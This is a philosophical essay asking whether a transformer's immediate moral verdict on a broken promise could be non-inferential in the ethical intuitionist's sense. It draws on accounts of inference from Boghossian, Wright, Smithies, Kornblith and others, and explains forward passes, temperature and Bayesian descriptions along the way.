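# Can a transformer's moral verdicts be non-inferential in the intuitionist's sense?

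## What intuitionists require and what a transformer does

Ethical intuitionism is the view that people can know some moral truths, or justifiably believe them, without inferring them from anything else they believe. British philosophers from Samuel Clarke in the early eighteenth century to W. D. Ross in the twentieth defended versions of it, usually together with views about what our duties are and the nature of moral facts. Intuitionism doesn't require those further views. Väyrynen (2008), in *Some Good and Bad News for Ethical Intuitionism*, takes the core doctrine to be only the claim about knowledge. Intuitionists need not posit a special moral faculty, and they can accept that intuitions sometimes mislead.

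Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer moral questions. Suppose a user tells one that Tom promised to return a book and then kept it because he liked it. The user asks whether that was wrong and wants an immediate answer with no working. The model answers "Yes". A person who replied that fast might add that it simply seems wrong. But the model produces its answer through billions of arithmetical operations, arranged in layers, with each layer working on the results of the one before. Its "Yes" therefore looks like the result of a calculation, which an intuition is not supposed to be.

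How much weight that impression can bear depends on what "inference" means to an intuitionist, and the word has a specific job there.

### The argument for non-inferential moral knowledge

Väyrynen sets out what he calls the standard argument for intuitionism. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Any ethical knowledge we have is either non-inferential, or based on reasonable inference from premises that are at least partly ethical, or based on reasonable inference from entirely non-ethical premises.
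2. No reasonable inference leads from entirely non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion. (This is the autonomy of ethics.)
3. So any ethical knowledge we have is either non-inferential or based on partly ethical premises.
4. All inferential knowledge rests, in the end, on some non-inferential knowledge. (This is foundationalism.)
5. So if we have any ethical knowledge, some of it is non-inferential.
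6. We do have some ethical knowledge. (This is the rejection of scepticism.)
7. So some of our ethical knowledge is non-inferential.

Someone defending the verdict on Tom might cite the facts that he made a promise and kept the book. If ethics is autonomous, one can't infer from those facts alone that he acted wrongly. The defence also needs an ethical claim, such as "breaking a promise is wrong", and one can ask what supports that claim. A more general ethical claim may support it, but then the same question arises again. Foundationalism says that these chains of support end somewhere. If they ended only at non-ethical claims, the verdict would ultimately be inferred from non-ethical premises alone, which the autonomy of ethics rules out. So at least one chain ends at an ethical claim.

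The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. It would be just as valid if it were about the future or unobservable particles instead of ethics, assuming that subject is autonomous too. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon thinks this counts against foundationalism, since it is hard to believe that we know anything about the future without inference. Väyrynen replies that an intuitionist can resist this objection, for instance by arguing that we can perceive moral properties, which would not show that we perceive future ones. But Väyrynen's support for intuitionism is conditional, because nobody has settled which properties people can perceive. We can still ask whether a machine could meet the intuitionist's standard, even if we haven't decided whether intuitionism is true.

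### The regress of reasons

That argument relies heavily on foundationalism, which philosophers usually defend with a regress argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* starts from the modest principle that evidence E can justify a belief P only if one has justification for accepting E. If I predict that Fred will die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, but I only have a hunch that he has it, my prediction is unjustified.

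If every justified belief got its justification by inference, P would need support from E1, E1 from E2, and so on. Reasoning in a circle doesn't seem to help, since P can hardly provide justification that it doesn't have yet. And no finite mind can complete an infinite chain of reasoning. So either nobody is justified in believing anything, or some beliefs have a justification that doesn't come from other beliefs.

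Coherentists and infinitists both avoid this conclusion. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how it fits with other beliefs, not by a linear chain of reasons. Infinitists accept the endless chain and argue that it is harmless, given how many propositions a mind can believe. Intuitionists who rely on the standard argument have to reject both positions.

Non-inferential knowledge is meant to stop this regress. Väyrynen explains that someone who knows something non-inferentially does not need to know any further proposition in order to know it. The test therefore concerns what a belief's justification depends on, not how the belief came to mind.

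In an example from Gilbert Harman, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton". The thought is *psychologically immediate*, meaning that no conscious reasoning leads up to it. But only people who know a good deal of physics have trustworthy hunches of this kind, and Sturgeon argues that the physicist's belief must rest on inference if it is to count as knowledge. A belief is *epistemically non-inferential* if its justification doesn't depend on other beliefs serving as evidence for it, so if Sturgeon is right, the physicist's belief doesn't qualify. Väyrynen goes further and allows that knowledge can be inferential even if the knower never made an inference, so long as its standing depends on their being able to infer it from other things they know. The speed of a judgement is therefore little evidence that it is epistemically non-inferential.

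It is also a mistake to treat everything a belief depends on as evidence for it. Nobody can judge that Tom broke a promise without having learned what promises are, and they may have acquired many other beliefs in learning it, but those beliefs need not be reasons for the judgment. There is even less reason to count a mere cause as evidence. Väyrynen repeats the epistemologist James Pryor's remark that sunglasses affect your visual experience but don't justify any of the beliefs you form by looking.

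### Self-evidence and seemings

Self-evidence is the traditional candidate for what stops the regress of justification. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, quotes Robert Audi's definition, which has become standard. A proposition is self-evident if it is true and if anyone who understands it adequately is thereby justified in believing it, and knows it when the belief rests on that understanding. Russ Shafer-Landau's version is similar and requires that one adequately understand and attentively consider just that proposition. In both, the understanding is not a premise, so there is no further belief to justify.

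A self-evident proposition need not be obvious. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which many people have to think about for a moment before they see that it is true.

Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, self-evidence, and understanding*, finds it peculiar to think that understanding a moral principle can justify believing it. If someone were asked why they believe a moral principle, "because I understand it" would be a very surprising answer. Understanding may be enough when a claim is true simply in virtue of its meaning, but the principles intuitionists care about are not true in that way, so Stratton-Lake wants evidence for them. He suggests that intuitionists drop self-evidence and appeal to the intuition itself, understood as a state in which something seems true.

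Michael Huemer had already built a theory on such states, called *seemings* or appearances. A seeming differs from a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other after you have measured both and know they are equal. In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism*, Huemer (2005) argues that it is reasonable, other things being equal, to take things to be as they appear, a principle he calls Phenomenal Conservatism. For Huemer, an intuition is a seeming that comes from thinking about a proposition, rather than from perceiving, remembering or introspecting, and that does not depend on inference from other beliefs. It gives a belief some justification, which the believer can lose by getting evidence against the belief or evidence that the intuition was unreliable. Philosophers call this loss *defeat*.

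Huemer doesn't count a moral impression as an intuition, however strong it is, if it depends on other beliefs. For example, it seems to many people that the United States should not have invaded Iraq in 2003, but that impression depends on beliefs about deaths and weapons.

Ross thought it self-evident that we have a duty to keep our promises, though other duties can outweigh it. "Tom was wrong to keep the book", by contrast, is a judgment about a particular act. Prichard, another intuitionist, was willing to call particular obligations self-evident. Audi, in *Intuition, inference, and rational disagreement in ethics*, says that intuitionists do not take singular moral judgments to be self-evident, but argues that such judgments can still be justified non-inferentially. So a defender of the verdict as an intuition should probably rely on seemings, or on Audi's looser requirement, which Stratton-Lake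 reports, that the believer not be basing the belief on a premise or argument at the time. Someone can meet that requirement while knowing that promise-breaking is wrong in general and being able to cite this in support of the verdict, as long as they did not use it to reach the verdict.

Someone can reach the answer "Yes, that was wrong" in two ways that look the same from the outside. They may have just found the act wrong on considering it, or they may have judged Tom's case by a rule about promises. If they used the rule, their judgment is more like the one about Iraq than like an intuition.

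### From the story to the "Yes"

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A neural network turns numbers into other numbers using a very large set of adjustable values, called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how training sets these weights. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting each next piece of text in an enormous body of text. Posttraining adjusts them further, using example conversations and human rankings of responses. By the time a user asks about Tom, training is over and the weights ordinarily stay fixed.

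Software first splits the user's message into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The network then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. At this point the vector for "kept" is the same as it would be in a story about keeping bees.

The vectors then go through the layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* updates every token's vector with information from other tokens (in models that generate text, only from earlier tokens). For each token, the network computes weights for how relevant the other tokens are and adds up their information in those proportions. This is how the vector for "it" in "kept it" can come to carry information about the book. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and different heads can track different relationships, such as which noun a verb agrees with. Each layer also runs every vector through its own small network, then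 passes the results on. Large models have dozens of layers, and some have more than a hundred.

By the middle of this process, the vectors hold far more than the identity of single words. An *intermediate representation* is a pattern of activity that carries information and that later layers use. A model might have such a pattern for "someone broke a promise", but we would need experiments to find out whether a given model does.

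After the last layer the network uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. In symbols, the result is

P(next token | all the tokens so far).

One run from the tokens to these probabilities is a *forward pass*. It gives "Yes" one probability and "No" another, and divides the rest among tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens, but it does not yet produce an answer.

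A separate procedure picks a token from the list. It can always take the most probable one, or it can *sample*, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is, by dividing every score by a number T before the conversion:

P(token) = exp(score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens.

Suppose the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" scores 2 points higher. The model will answer "Yes" about 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 98 per cent of the time at 0.5, although the network's computation is the same. This is a reason to be wary of treating the probability as the model's confidence that Tom did wrong. Millière and Buckner report a more general form of this worry from Keeling and Street, who see no good way to get from the probability of a string of text to a degree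 of belief in what the text means.

The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and runs another forward pass to produce the next one, repeating this until the answer is complete. This loop makes *written reasoning* possible. Developers now train many models to generate a stretch of text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In Tom's case, a model might write that he made a promise, that keeping the book breaks it and that liking a book is no excuse, and only then answer "Yes". Each of those sentences is part of the input to the passes that follow, so the model can draw on it.

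A user who demands an immediate answer rules out written reasoning. With some models this requires switching reasoning off, because they otherwise write it where the user can't see it. If the model's first token is "Yes", a single forward pass produced the probabilities behind it with no written steps, though that pass still went through the model's layers in sequence.

### "Inference" as engineers use the word

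Engineers call any run of a trained model "inference", but that usage doesn't settle whether a transformer's moral verdicts are inferential in the intuitionist's sense. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines inference, for large language models, as using a trained model to generate a response to a prompt, and mentions that statisticians use the word somewhat differently. European law uses the term similarly. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list seven elements of the legal definition, one of which is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

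On this usage, everything a model produces is an inference by definition, including the verdict on Tom. So is the price that a formula predicts by multiplying a house's floor area by a fixed number, yet nobody thinks the formula has premises it must be justified in believing.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard on AI vocabulary, shifts between the two senses of inference. It defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", which a philosopher could nearly accept, but a note adds that in AI a premise may be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. Raw data can't be justified or unjustified, so it can't be part of a regress of reasons. The engineers' sense is fine for engineering, but it doesn't bear on whether the justification of a moral belief depends on other beliefs.

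### The layered-computation argument

A more serious argument appeals to what happens during the forward pass, whatever anyone calls it:

1. The model's verdict that Tom acted wrongly results from many computational steps over intermediate representations.
2. Any process that arrives at a verdict through many steps over representations is an inference.
3. So the model arrives at its verdict by inference.
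4. Nobody arrives at an intuition by inference.
5. So the model's verdict cannot express an intuition.

Asking for an immediate answer doesn't avoid this argument, because it removes the written reasoning but leaves every layer in place. The argument also applies beyond Tom. Any transformer of this kind reaches all its verdicts in the same way, so if the argument succeeds, no training method or choice of question could give such a model an intuition.

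The description of the forward pass supports the opening premise, at least in the loose sense of "representation" common in machine learning. The claim that intuitions don't come from inference is close to a definition. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that many steps over representations always amount to an inference. That premise would have large consequences for people too, because so much unconscious processing lies behind a human judgment. Philosophers like Sturgeon lend it some support, since they accept that a person can make an inference without being aware of it or able to state the premises.

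The conclusion follows only if "inference" means the same thing throughout. In the premise about intuitions, it must mean what intuitionists mean by it, a transition that makes the verdict depend on other beliefs for its justification. So the premise about computation must also be true in that sense.

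## What makes a mental step an inference

Philosophers disagree about what makes a step from one thought to another an inference. Most of their accounts require more than a series of steps over representations. Much of the recent debate responds to Paul Boghossian, who sets one of the most demanding standards.

### Boghossian's taking condition

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes waking up, remembering that it rained last night, and concluding that the streets are wet, since he knows that rain would have wet them. The earlier thoughts lead to the last one, but inferring must take more than that. He also describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought brings on the second because of what it is about, but the depressive isn't concluding from his having fun that the world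 is full of suffering.

Under Boghossian's *taking condition*, someone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. The depressive doesn't meet this condition, because he doesn't take the fact that he is having fun to support the thought that follows.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, later arranged what people call inference on a scale. Fully explicit reasoning is at the top, at 2.0. Someone who judged Tom this way would go over the facts, ask what else they give her reason to believe, see that they support the conclusion that he acted wrongly, know which principle of reasoning licenses the step, and believe the conclusion because of all this. At 1.75, she sees that the conclusion follows but can't identify the principle. At 1.5, the conclusion simply comes to her, as it does with the wet streets, and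 she has no explicit thought about support. Level 1.25 is for children, who may not be capable of such a thought. Jack, playing hide-and-seek, sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree and reasons that she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree. Other animals are below children on the scale, followed by the human visual system and then computers.

Boghossian asks which of these belong together for the purposes of epistemology, and proposes three marks. The first is *basing*, which means that you make the premises your reason for believing the conclusion. The second is *quality*, which means that the reasons your belief then rests on may be good or bad. A logical connection isn't enough for a good reason. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but nobody could reasonably infer it from them in a single step. The third is *responsibility*.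 We hold people responsible for how well they reason, whereas we don't hold them directly responsible for how well they digest, even though digestion can also go well or badly.

Boghossian thinks all four human levels have these marks and nothing below them does. We hold people responsible only for what happens at the *personal level*, where states and acts are those of the whole person. The visual system works at the *subpersonal level*, the level of parts and systems within a person. Animals probably lack the necessary control over their thinking. In a single sentence, he rules out machines on the grounds that we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible.

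If Boghossian is right, the layered-computation argument fails, because the steps a model goes through to reach "Yes", however many there are, are not inferences in the sense that matters to epistemology. But this doesn't make the "Yes" an intuition, because a process can be non-inferential, as digestion is, without producing justified moral beliefs.

His case against machines is also rather weak. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, points out that toddlers and animals act for reasons, good and bad, although we don't blame them for what they do. Blame seems to require the ability to reflect on one's reasons, not just to have them. So the fact that nobody blames computers for their reasoning doesn't show that they never believe one thing on the basis of another. That might still be true of them, for instance because they have no beliefs.

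Boghossian's standard would also leave out many human intuitions. His 2012 paper borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, quick and automatic, and System 2, slow and effortful. Boghossian lists giving an intuitive verdict on a thought experiment as an example of System 1 thinking, and says his interest is in "System 1.5 and up". A person's instant verdict on Tom would therefore fall outside his subject, along with the model's.

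### The regress

The taking condition requires you to take the premises to support the conclusion, which raises an old difficulty about how you came to take them that way. If you inferred that they support it, that inference needed a taking of its own, which needed another inference, and so on, so you could never have started. Boghossian calls this the ingress regress.

The egress regress concerns the step from taking premises to support a conclusion to drawing that conclusion. Taking the premises to support it seems to involve a general thought, such as that whenever "P" and "if P then Q" are true, Q is true as well. To apply this thought to the rain and the streets, you have to recognise that they are a case of it and move to the conclusion, which looks like an inference from the general thought.

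Having a subpersonal mechanism do the taking doesn't help with either problem, as Wright (2013) explains in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*. Suppose the mechanism contains a state that registers support. If what it registers is general, the mechanism must still apply it to the case, and the regress returns. If there is a separate state for each particular inference, the mechanism must be able to produce endlessly many states, because people can make endlessly many new inferences. Presumably it would derive them from some general store of information, which would be inference again. The regress is still a problem at this level because a part of a person can no more complete an infinite task than the whole person can. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't help to find a component in a neural network that marked some transitions as well supported.

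Boghossian answers the ingress regress by saying that the most basic takings are themselves intuitive. A thinker has a vivid intellectual impression, which comes from neither inference nor testimony, that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Boghossian answers the egress regress with the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention guides his strokes without his having to infer anything from it.

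Smithies doubts that the tennis example is a case of non-inferential guidance. The player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is now coming to his left. That belief combines with his conditional intention to produce the intention to hit a backhand now. This step has the form of an inference, even if he has no time to think it through. Smithies seems right about the example, though he admits he hasn't shown that non-inferential guidance is impossible.

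The reply about intuition limits what the layered-computation argument can show. On Boghossian's view, anyone who makes inferences must have intuitions about what supports what. So someone who says that a model infers its verdict on Tom, in his sense of "infers", must credit the model with some intuitions. They could still deny that the verdict is one of them, but they couldn't use the argument to show that no layered network has intuitions.

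Boghossian's treatment of quick inferences also contains a tension. Nobody seems to think explicitly about support when concluding that the streets are wet, so he says that the taking is tacit. He compares it to the rules for unlocking a phone, which you first follow deliberately and later follow with your mind on other things. Smithies replies that a tacit taking must be something like a standing disposition to believe that the premises support the conclusion. But an intuition was supposed to stop the regress because it is a conscious experience, which can justify a belief without needing justification. A disposition isn't an experience, so the tacit taking in quick inferences appears to be different from the intuition that was supposed to stop the regress.

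### Inference without taking

Wright concludes that we should drop the taking condition. He replaces it with his Simple Proposal, on which you infer a conclusion from some premises when you accept the premises and move to accepting the conclusion for the reason that you accept them. You needn't have any view about whether the premises support the conclusion.

Wright models this on ordinary action. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is a six-pack in the fridge heads for the kitchen. Her desire and belief fully explain why she goes, so we don't need to add that she accepts a principle that she should do what will satisfy her desires. If she regularly failed to act on her supposed beliefs and desires, we would doubt that she had them rather than conclude that she lacked the principle. Wright thinks that conforming to basic rules of inference is likewise part of having beliefs, so a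 thinker doesn't need to represent those rules.

Wright admits a difficulty with bad inferences. Some people regularly commit the fallacy "if P then Q; not P; so not Q". Conforming to a fallacy can't be part of what it takes to have beliefs, so something else must make these steps inferences. Wright says he would know what that is if he knew what it is to act for one reason and not another, but he has no analysis of that.

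Smithies also rejects the taking condition, mainly because it implies that people lack knowledge they plainly have. A toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!" knows who has come home, but presumably has no concept of one thing supporting another. In another of his cases, you go to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain, and wake up knowing that they will cancel your bike ride. Boghossian would call this a sudden intuition, caused by your past experience rather than inferred from premises you weren't aware of. Smithies answers that you know the ride is off only if you also know about the forecast and about your friend. If you had merely guessed that your friend hates rain, you would only be guessing about the ride. So your conclusion depends on the background beliefs for its justification as well as its existence.

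Intuitionists deny that intuitions depend on other beliefs in this way, so the bike ride suggests a test for the verdict on Tom. Suppose that someone's belief that promise-breaking is generally wrong turned out to be groundless. If the verdict on Tom would then lose its justification too, it is like the belief about the bike ride, however suddenly it came. An intuitionist can say that it need not, because Tom's act may seem wrong in its own right, and the general belief may even rest on cases like his. The number of steps that came before the verdict doesn't settle whether its justification depends on the general belief.

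In an inference, one belief must cause another in the right way, and nobody, Smithies included, has managed to say in general what that way is. Smithies borrows a case from the philosopher John Turri in which a neural malfunction makes a man's belief that the lettuce has wilted cause a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. The wilted lettuce isn't the man's reason for his belief about football. Smithies argues that the taking condition doesn't solve the problem, because a taking can also cause a belief in the wrong way. If the depressive takes his fun to support a gloomy conclusion, and this sets off, by mere association, the belief that he is the King of Spain, he hasn't inferred that belief.

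Susanna Siegel also thinks that people can infer without reckoning that their premises support the conclusion, and she extends the idea to perception. Boghossian names her as an opponent of his claim that we don't hold people responsible for what their visual systems do. He objects to all such views that, without an aim and a taking, a thinker has the premise and then finds himself with the conclusion, and nothing distinguishes this from association. Wright and Smithies can say that the difference lies in the thinker's reasons. They are relying on a notion they can't define, but Boghossian relies on it too when he requires that the thinker draw the conclusion *because of* the taking.

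Even without the taking condition, a language model that inferred a verdict would have to accept the premises, and its accepting them would have to be its reason for the verdict. If a researcher found that a pattern for "someone broke a promise" affected the output, that would identify a cause of the output but leave open whether the cause was also a reason.

### Rules, contents and associations

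Other philosophers try to define inference by the kind of transition it is, without mentioning the thinker's reasons. Hilary Kornblith's account is the most permissive of these. A frog will suck up a rolling pellet as if it were a fly, and will do the same with every pellet that follows. A piping plover is more flexible. It pretends to have a broken wing to lead predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for an animal it has learned is harmless. Kornblith says that the plover reasons, because it goes through transitions in which representations interact on the basis of their content.

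Kornblith's standard is very close to the premise in the layered-computation argument. If the patterns inside a transformer are representations, and their content drives what later layers do, then the model's verdict on Tom is an inference by that standard. The standard counterexample is Boghossian's depressive, whose thoughts also interact on the basis of their content. Smithies objects that the case is underdescribed, since the depressive probably already believes that the world is full of suffering, and the thought about fun just brings this belief to mind. But Kornblith can't use that reply, because a thought that brings a related belief to mind is still one representation acting on another because of its content. He would have to count this as reasoning or add a further condition.

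Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, agree that inference can be fast, automatic and unconscious, but think it must also follow logical rules and operate on representations with a sentence-like structure. In one of their examples, a student named Marcus goes through a harsh initiation to join a fraternity and afterwards likes it more than someone who joined a similar one without hazing. Mere association should make him like it less, because the hazing was unpleasant. The usual explanation is that Marcus believes that he isn't stupid and that he would be stupid to suffer for a mediocre group, so he concludes that the group is excellent.

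They also cite an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues on deduction without awareness. People saw a sentence of the form "if P then Q" for two and a half seconds. P then flashed for a twentieth of a second, with masks before and after it to keep it from awareness. This made Q easier to process. When Q was flashed instead, P did not become easier to process, although the first sentence had mentioned both. We would expect an associative link to work in either direction, so the result suggests that something in the participants' minds was following the valid rule.

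Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call such steps *bare inferential transitions*. A move from state A to state B is one if it meets the following conditions:

1. A and B are discursive, which means that they have parts in the way a sentence does. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words, and there are wrong places to cut it. A picture of a banana can be cut anywhere, and each piece still shows part of the scene.
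2. The system's architecture contains a rule that A and B fit because of their structure, whatever they are about, leaving aside logical words such as "if" and "not".
3. Nothing else intervenes to produce the move.

It is enough that the system would move from states like A to states like B if nothing interfered. The system need not represent the rule, so the rule is not a further premise and the regress stops. A person who is also disposed to think "A, therefore B" makes a *rich* inferential transition, which is this account's version of Boghossian's explicit taking.

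An inference also responds to evidence in a way that an association doesn't. If you found out that bananas are really red, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it's a banana. But you can't argue someone out of associating bananas with yellow, and have to weaken the association by presenting one without the other.

This account distinguishes two mechanisms that could produce the verdict about Tom. The first represents that Tom broke a promise and that anyone who breaks a promise acts wrongly, then applies a general rule to the two representations. That would be a bare inferential transition, provided the representations had the right structure. The second goes straight from "broke a promise" to "acted wrongly". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss a similar step, from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured", and hold that it is an inference only if the thinker also represents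 that red things are coloured. By that standard, the direct step about Tom isn't an inference, even if it is reliable and takes many layers.

One objection to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account is that logical structure fits much ordinary reasoning poorly. When people predict rain from dark clouds, no logical form guarantees the prediction. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hope that theories of a probabilistic language of thought will extend their account to such reasoning, but they have not yet shown this. They also say that they are describing psychology and leaving justification aside. Finding a bare inferential transition in a network would therefore show something about how the network reached its verdict, but it would take a further argument to show that the verdict's justification depended on the premises.

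Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, draws a similar distinction without requiring sentence-like structure. Shea asks why a good computational step leads from truths to truths, or at least to probable truths. The step from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is *non-content-specific* computation, because the same procedure works for meerkats or anything else. But a thinker may also move directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", without using a premise about dogs in general. This step is *content-specific*, since it works only because dogs happen to bark. Being disposed to make it doesn't help the thinker draw conclusions about parrots.

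A neural network multiplies and adds in the same way whatever the numbers stand for, but this doesn't make all its processing non-content-specific, because Shea's distinction applies to patterns of activity across a layer and what they represent. At that level, he thinks, many learned steps are content-specific. In networks that classify images, for instance, one arrangement of edges leads to one shape and another arrangement to a different shape, with no common principle that would predict both. He also noted early evidence that some parts of transformers perform more general operations, such as tracking which words refer to the same thing. Millière and Buckner report more recent evidence of circuits that follow general rules.

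Shea's distinction is one way to make precise the difference between following a rule and having an association. In Tom's case, the difference is whether the network would put a different wrong and a different principle through the same procedure, or has learned separately what to say about broken promises. But the distinction doesn't separate inference from everything else. Shea himself calls the step from dog to barking an inference, though it is content-specific. And a program that measures the distance between any two lists of numbers is non-content-specific, but it doesn't draw a conclusion by doing so.

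Cameron Buckner has proposed a minimal standard for inference that animals without language could meet. As Millière and Buckner describe it, inference requires neither sentence-like representations nor logical rules. An animal can make a practical inference by classifying a situation by its similarity to others, using rules of thumb suited to its environment. A language model would meet the standard if generalisable, structure-sensitive procedures guided the changes in its internal states, but not if it were only activating memorised input-output pairs.

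Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would object that sorting by similarity involves no logical rule. For an intuitionist, Buckner's standard may count too much as inference. Recognising that Tom's act resembles other betrayals could be what happens when someone simply sees that it was wrong. Even if that recognition is inference in Buckner's sense, it doesn't follow that the verdict depends on the similar cases as premises for its justification.

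### Does the visual system literally infer?

The dispute closest to the layered-computation argument is about perception. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that what we see is the conclusion of unconscious inferences from the stimulation of our senses. For example, a distant person makes a smaller image on your retina than a nearby one but doesn't look smaller. According to Emmert's law, an object's apparent size is proportional to its apparent distance multiplied by the angle it takes up on the retina. On a theory like Helmholtz's, the visual system infers the size from its estimates of the distance and the angle.

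Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, argues that perceptual inferences are inferences in the ordinary sense. He starts from Gilbert Harman's view that reasoning adjusts a whole body of beliefs at once, to make it more explanatory and coherent while changing as little as possible. Suppose you believe P and "if P then Q", but have strong evidence against Q. You might well give up "if P then Q", which someone who only drew conclusions from a list of premises would never do. On this view, a transition can be an inference if it tends to preserve truth, even if it isn't deliberate or conscious and the thinker doesn't represent it as a good inference.

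Ludwig and Munroe, in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, deny that subpersonal systems infer anything. Inferences need a subject who has beliefs and takes some of them to support others. So if the person isn't making the supposed inferences about retinal angles, some smaller agent inside the person must be. But the function of a belief is to guide action in light of what one wants, and parts of the visual system, though they have functions as hearts do, don't want anything. They also lack the concepts in Emmert's law, such as angle, distance and multiplication, because having a concept means being able to use it in more than one narrow task.

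Ludwig and Munroe add that even if there were such an agent, its reasoning would explain how the person sees, but not how cognition is possible. Explaining its reasoning by a still smaller reasoner begins a regress, and if we can explain what it does without mentioning inference, we could have explained the person's vision that way from the start. They accept scientists' talk of inference as a useful guide to how the system works, but they call what happens in the system an inference *facsimile*, which is similar to an inference in some respects.

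Kiefer and his opponents disagree less than you would think from their slogans. He thinks perceptual inferences are unconscious but made by the person, using general knowledge of the world, and not by a small reasoner inside an isolated visual module. The two sides disagree partly about whether vision is that open to the rest of the mind, which is an empirical question, and partly about how much it takes for something to count as a belief.

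Kiefer also gives the layered-computation argument only limited support. He discusses a network called the Helmholtz machine, which interprets an image in one pass from its input layer upwards. He says this pass is arguably not inference in Harman's sense, because the higher layers have no chance to influence the lower ones. He also suggests that "simple feedforward systems" may not have genuine representations, in which case they don't genuinely infer. A transformer isn't simple, but within a forward pass information goes only from earlier layers to later ones. So even a philosopher who takes unconscious inference literally might hesitate to say that a transformer's immediate "Yes" results from inference.

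### What a Bayesian description leaves open

Researchers often describe brains and artificial networks as performing Bayesian inference, and this can look like a proof that they infer. Bayes' rule says how confident one should be in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E. It can be written as

P(H given E) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a + b))),

where *a* is the logarithm of the odds of H before the evidence, and *b* is the logarithm of how many times more probable E is if H is true than if it is false. Suppose H starts with odds of 1 to 4, and the evidence is 8 times more probable if H is true. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent. In the formula, *a* is −1.39 and *b* is 2.08, and their sum of 0.69 gives the same answer.

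Kiefer's main example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski built in 1983. Each unit is either on or off, and its chance of being on depends on its input from other units. With one active input, the chance is

P(unit is on) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w − t))),

where *w* is the strength of the connection and *t* is the unit's threshold. This is the same formula. If we let one unit stand for the hypothesis and the other for the evidence, and read the connection as *b* and the negative of the threshold as *a*, the unit follows Bayes' rule exactly. As the whole network settles, it moves towards a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence and one another.

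The match is real, but it depends on an interpretation that the equations don't supply. The same is true of the final step in a language model. In the earlier example, "Yes" scored 2 points higher than "No" and so had a probability of about 88 per cent. Bayes' rule also gives about 88 per cent when the prior opinion and the evidence add up to 2. So the model could be described as starting with no opinion about Tom and receiving evidence of 2, or as starting with an opinion of 1 and receiving evidence of 1. Some interpretation of this kind would fit any scores, even those of a model that had learned to approve of breaking promises.

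Ludwig and Munroe can accept all the mathematics. They argue that conforming to Bayes' rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for inference. People who ignore base rates, such as how rare a disease is, still make inferences, though bad ones. And an association could happen to shift someone's confidence by the right amount without being an inference.

Kiefer replies that a person who ignores the base rate may be reasoning correctly about the wrong problem, as if the base rate were 50 per cent. He doubts that association differs in kind from simple induction, because the strength of a learned association also tends to depend on how often one thing accompanies another. In his view, a tendency to lead from true representations to true ones makes a transition inferential, so the process must operate on things that can be true or false. He accepts that his account is trivial if having content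 that can be true or false is trivial, and offers a partial theory of content on which it isn't. On that theory, a system represents the world when its overall structure mirrors the world's. Ludwig and Munroe think that belief requires more. A Bayesian description can't settle who is right, because anyone who gives one already assumes that the units stand for hypotheses.

It also leaves out what kind of prior is involved, which intuitionists need to know. In the network, a prior is just a threshold. The formula is the same whether a person's prior is a belief they could be asked to give reasons for or something more like Pryor's sunglasses, which alter what you see without being evidence for it.

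### The accounts applied to Tom

Kornblith's account comes closest to supporting the premise that many steps over representations always amount to an inference. But the case of the depressive shows that one representation can lead to another because of its content without being a reason for it, and the layered-computation argument works only if the model's verdict depends on reasons. On the accounts that do concern reasons, such as Wright's and Smithies's, the number of steps doesn't matter. So the premise is unsupported in the sense the argument requires. A particular model might still infer its verdict on Tom, but whether it does depends on facts that a description of a forward pass doesn't include.

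The table assumes that the model answers "Yes" immediately, with no written reasoning.

| Account | Is the verdict an inference? | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Boghossian: taking condition and three marks | No | We don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. To qualify, the model would need control over its reasoning and would have to take its premises to support the verdict. |
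| Wright, Smithies and Siegel: no taking required | Depends | Whether the model has beliefs, and whether one of them is its reason for the verdict and not merely a cause of it |
| Kornblith: content-sensitive transitions | Yes, if the internal patterns are representations | Whether their content drives the later steps |
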